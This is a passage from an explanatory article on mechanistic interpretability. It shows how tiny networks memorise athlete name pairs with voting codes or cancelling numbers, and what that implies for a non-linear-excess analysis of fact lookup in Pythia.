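|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two AND neurons are enough to fill in the table. One is active when each token is 1 or 3, which fills in the four corners. The other is active when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second is 2, which fills in the remaining ones. Each neuron's block is an outer product, so the neurons split the table into rank-one parts.

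Trained neurons use fractional values and can subtract, so their blocks are much less tidy. The best hand-made solution reached only 1.58 bits per parameter, and how the trained networks do better is still unexplained. This toy model had a single hidden layer, and the researcher knew every fact and key, so Pythia's size and the many other things it has learned cannot be the only reasons memorised facts are hard to trace.

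### Eight athletes and six neurons

Even smaller networks show what an explanation could look like. For example, a network can be given the task of recognising eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. It receives a first name and a surname as separate inputs, and must accept the eight real combinations and reject all others. No two athletes share a first name or surname, so knowing one pair doesn't help with another, except by ruling out names already taken.

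One solution uses six neurons and assigns each athlete a different three-digit binary code. For each digit, one neuron covers the four athletes who have a 1 there, and another covers the four who have a 0. A neuron is active only if both the first name and the surname belong to its group. A real athlete's two names have the same code, so exactly three neurons are active, while the codes in an invented combination differ in at least one digit, so at most two are. Subtracting 2.5 from the number of active neurons therefore gives a positive score only for real athletes.

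The other solution uses two neurons to detect wrong names. Each first name has a number and its surname has the opposite number, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning, and +3 for Michael and −3 for Jordan. Only real names add up to zero. One neuron responds to positive sums and the other to negative sums, and the network rejects the name if either neuron is active.

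| Name | Votes for, minus 2.5 | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Peyton Ruth | −0.5 | 1 |
| Babe Jordan | −2.5 | −2 |

Both networks support part of the memorisation argument. One of the six neurons responds to Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi, who share only a digit in an arbitrary code. The numbers in the two-neuron network are equally arbitrary, and neither network has useful macrofeatures. Yet each can be explained simply, without just listing its eight facts, and someone who knew the trick could recognise it in the weights.

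The networks also show why the number of neurons is a poor measure of capacity. The six-neuron design extends to 64 athletes with 12 neurons, and the two-neuron design works for any number of athletes, because the information is in the weights. For 1,500 athletes, each name would need a different number, which takes about 11 bits to specify. Neighbouring numbers would differ by less than a thousandth of the full range, so a little noise in the input could make an invented name look real.

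Neither trick would be enough for Pythia. If Michael Jordan, Michael Smith and Will Smith are all real, the two-neuron network has to give Jordan and Smith the same number, and Michael and Will the same number, so it also accepts Will Jordan, even if that name is not real. Its output shows only that a name is famous, not whose name it is, so later layers could not use it to look up a sport. The six voting neurons do preserve the athlete's code.

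A trained six-neuron network was expected to use the same voting code as the designed one. A couple of its neurons did vote for real names in this way, but others formed pairs that voted against invented names, which was unexpected. Networks with only two neurons could learn the cancelling numbers through training, although training sometimes needed help. Even with eight facts, training combined two mechanisms, so a test for only one of them would have given a partial result.

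This bears on how to read the Pythia test based on non-linear excess, which an AND gate raises from 0 to 1. The neuron that responds to positive sums instead changes it from 0 to

0 (Michael Jordan) − 0 (Peyton Jordan) − 1 (Michael Manning) + 0 (Peyton Manning) = −1.

This neuron also combines the two names in a single step, but its excess falls. The Google DeepMind team counted only neurons whose excess rose, which accounted for about 23 percent of the non-linear signal. If Pythia has neurons that suppress a sport for mismatched names, the team did not count them, and the 23 percent figure may understate how much of the lookup happens in one step.
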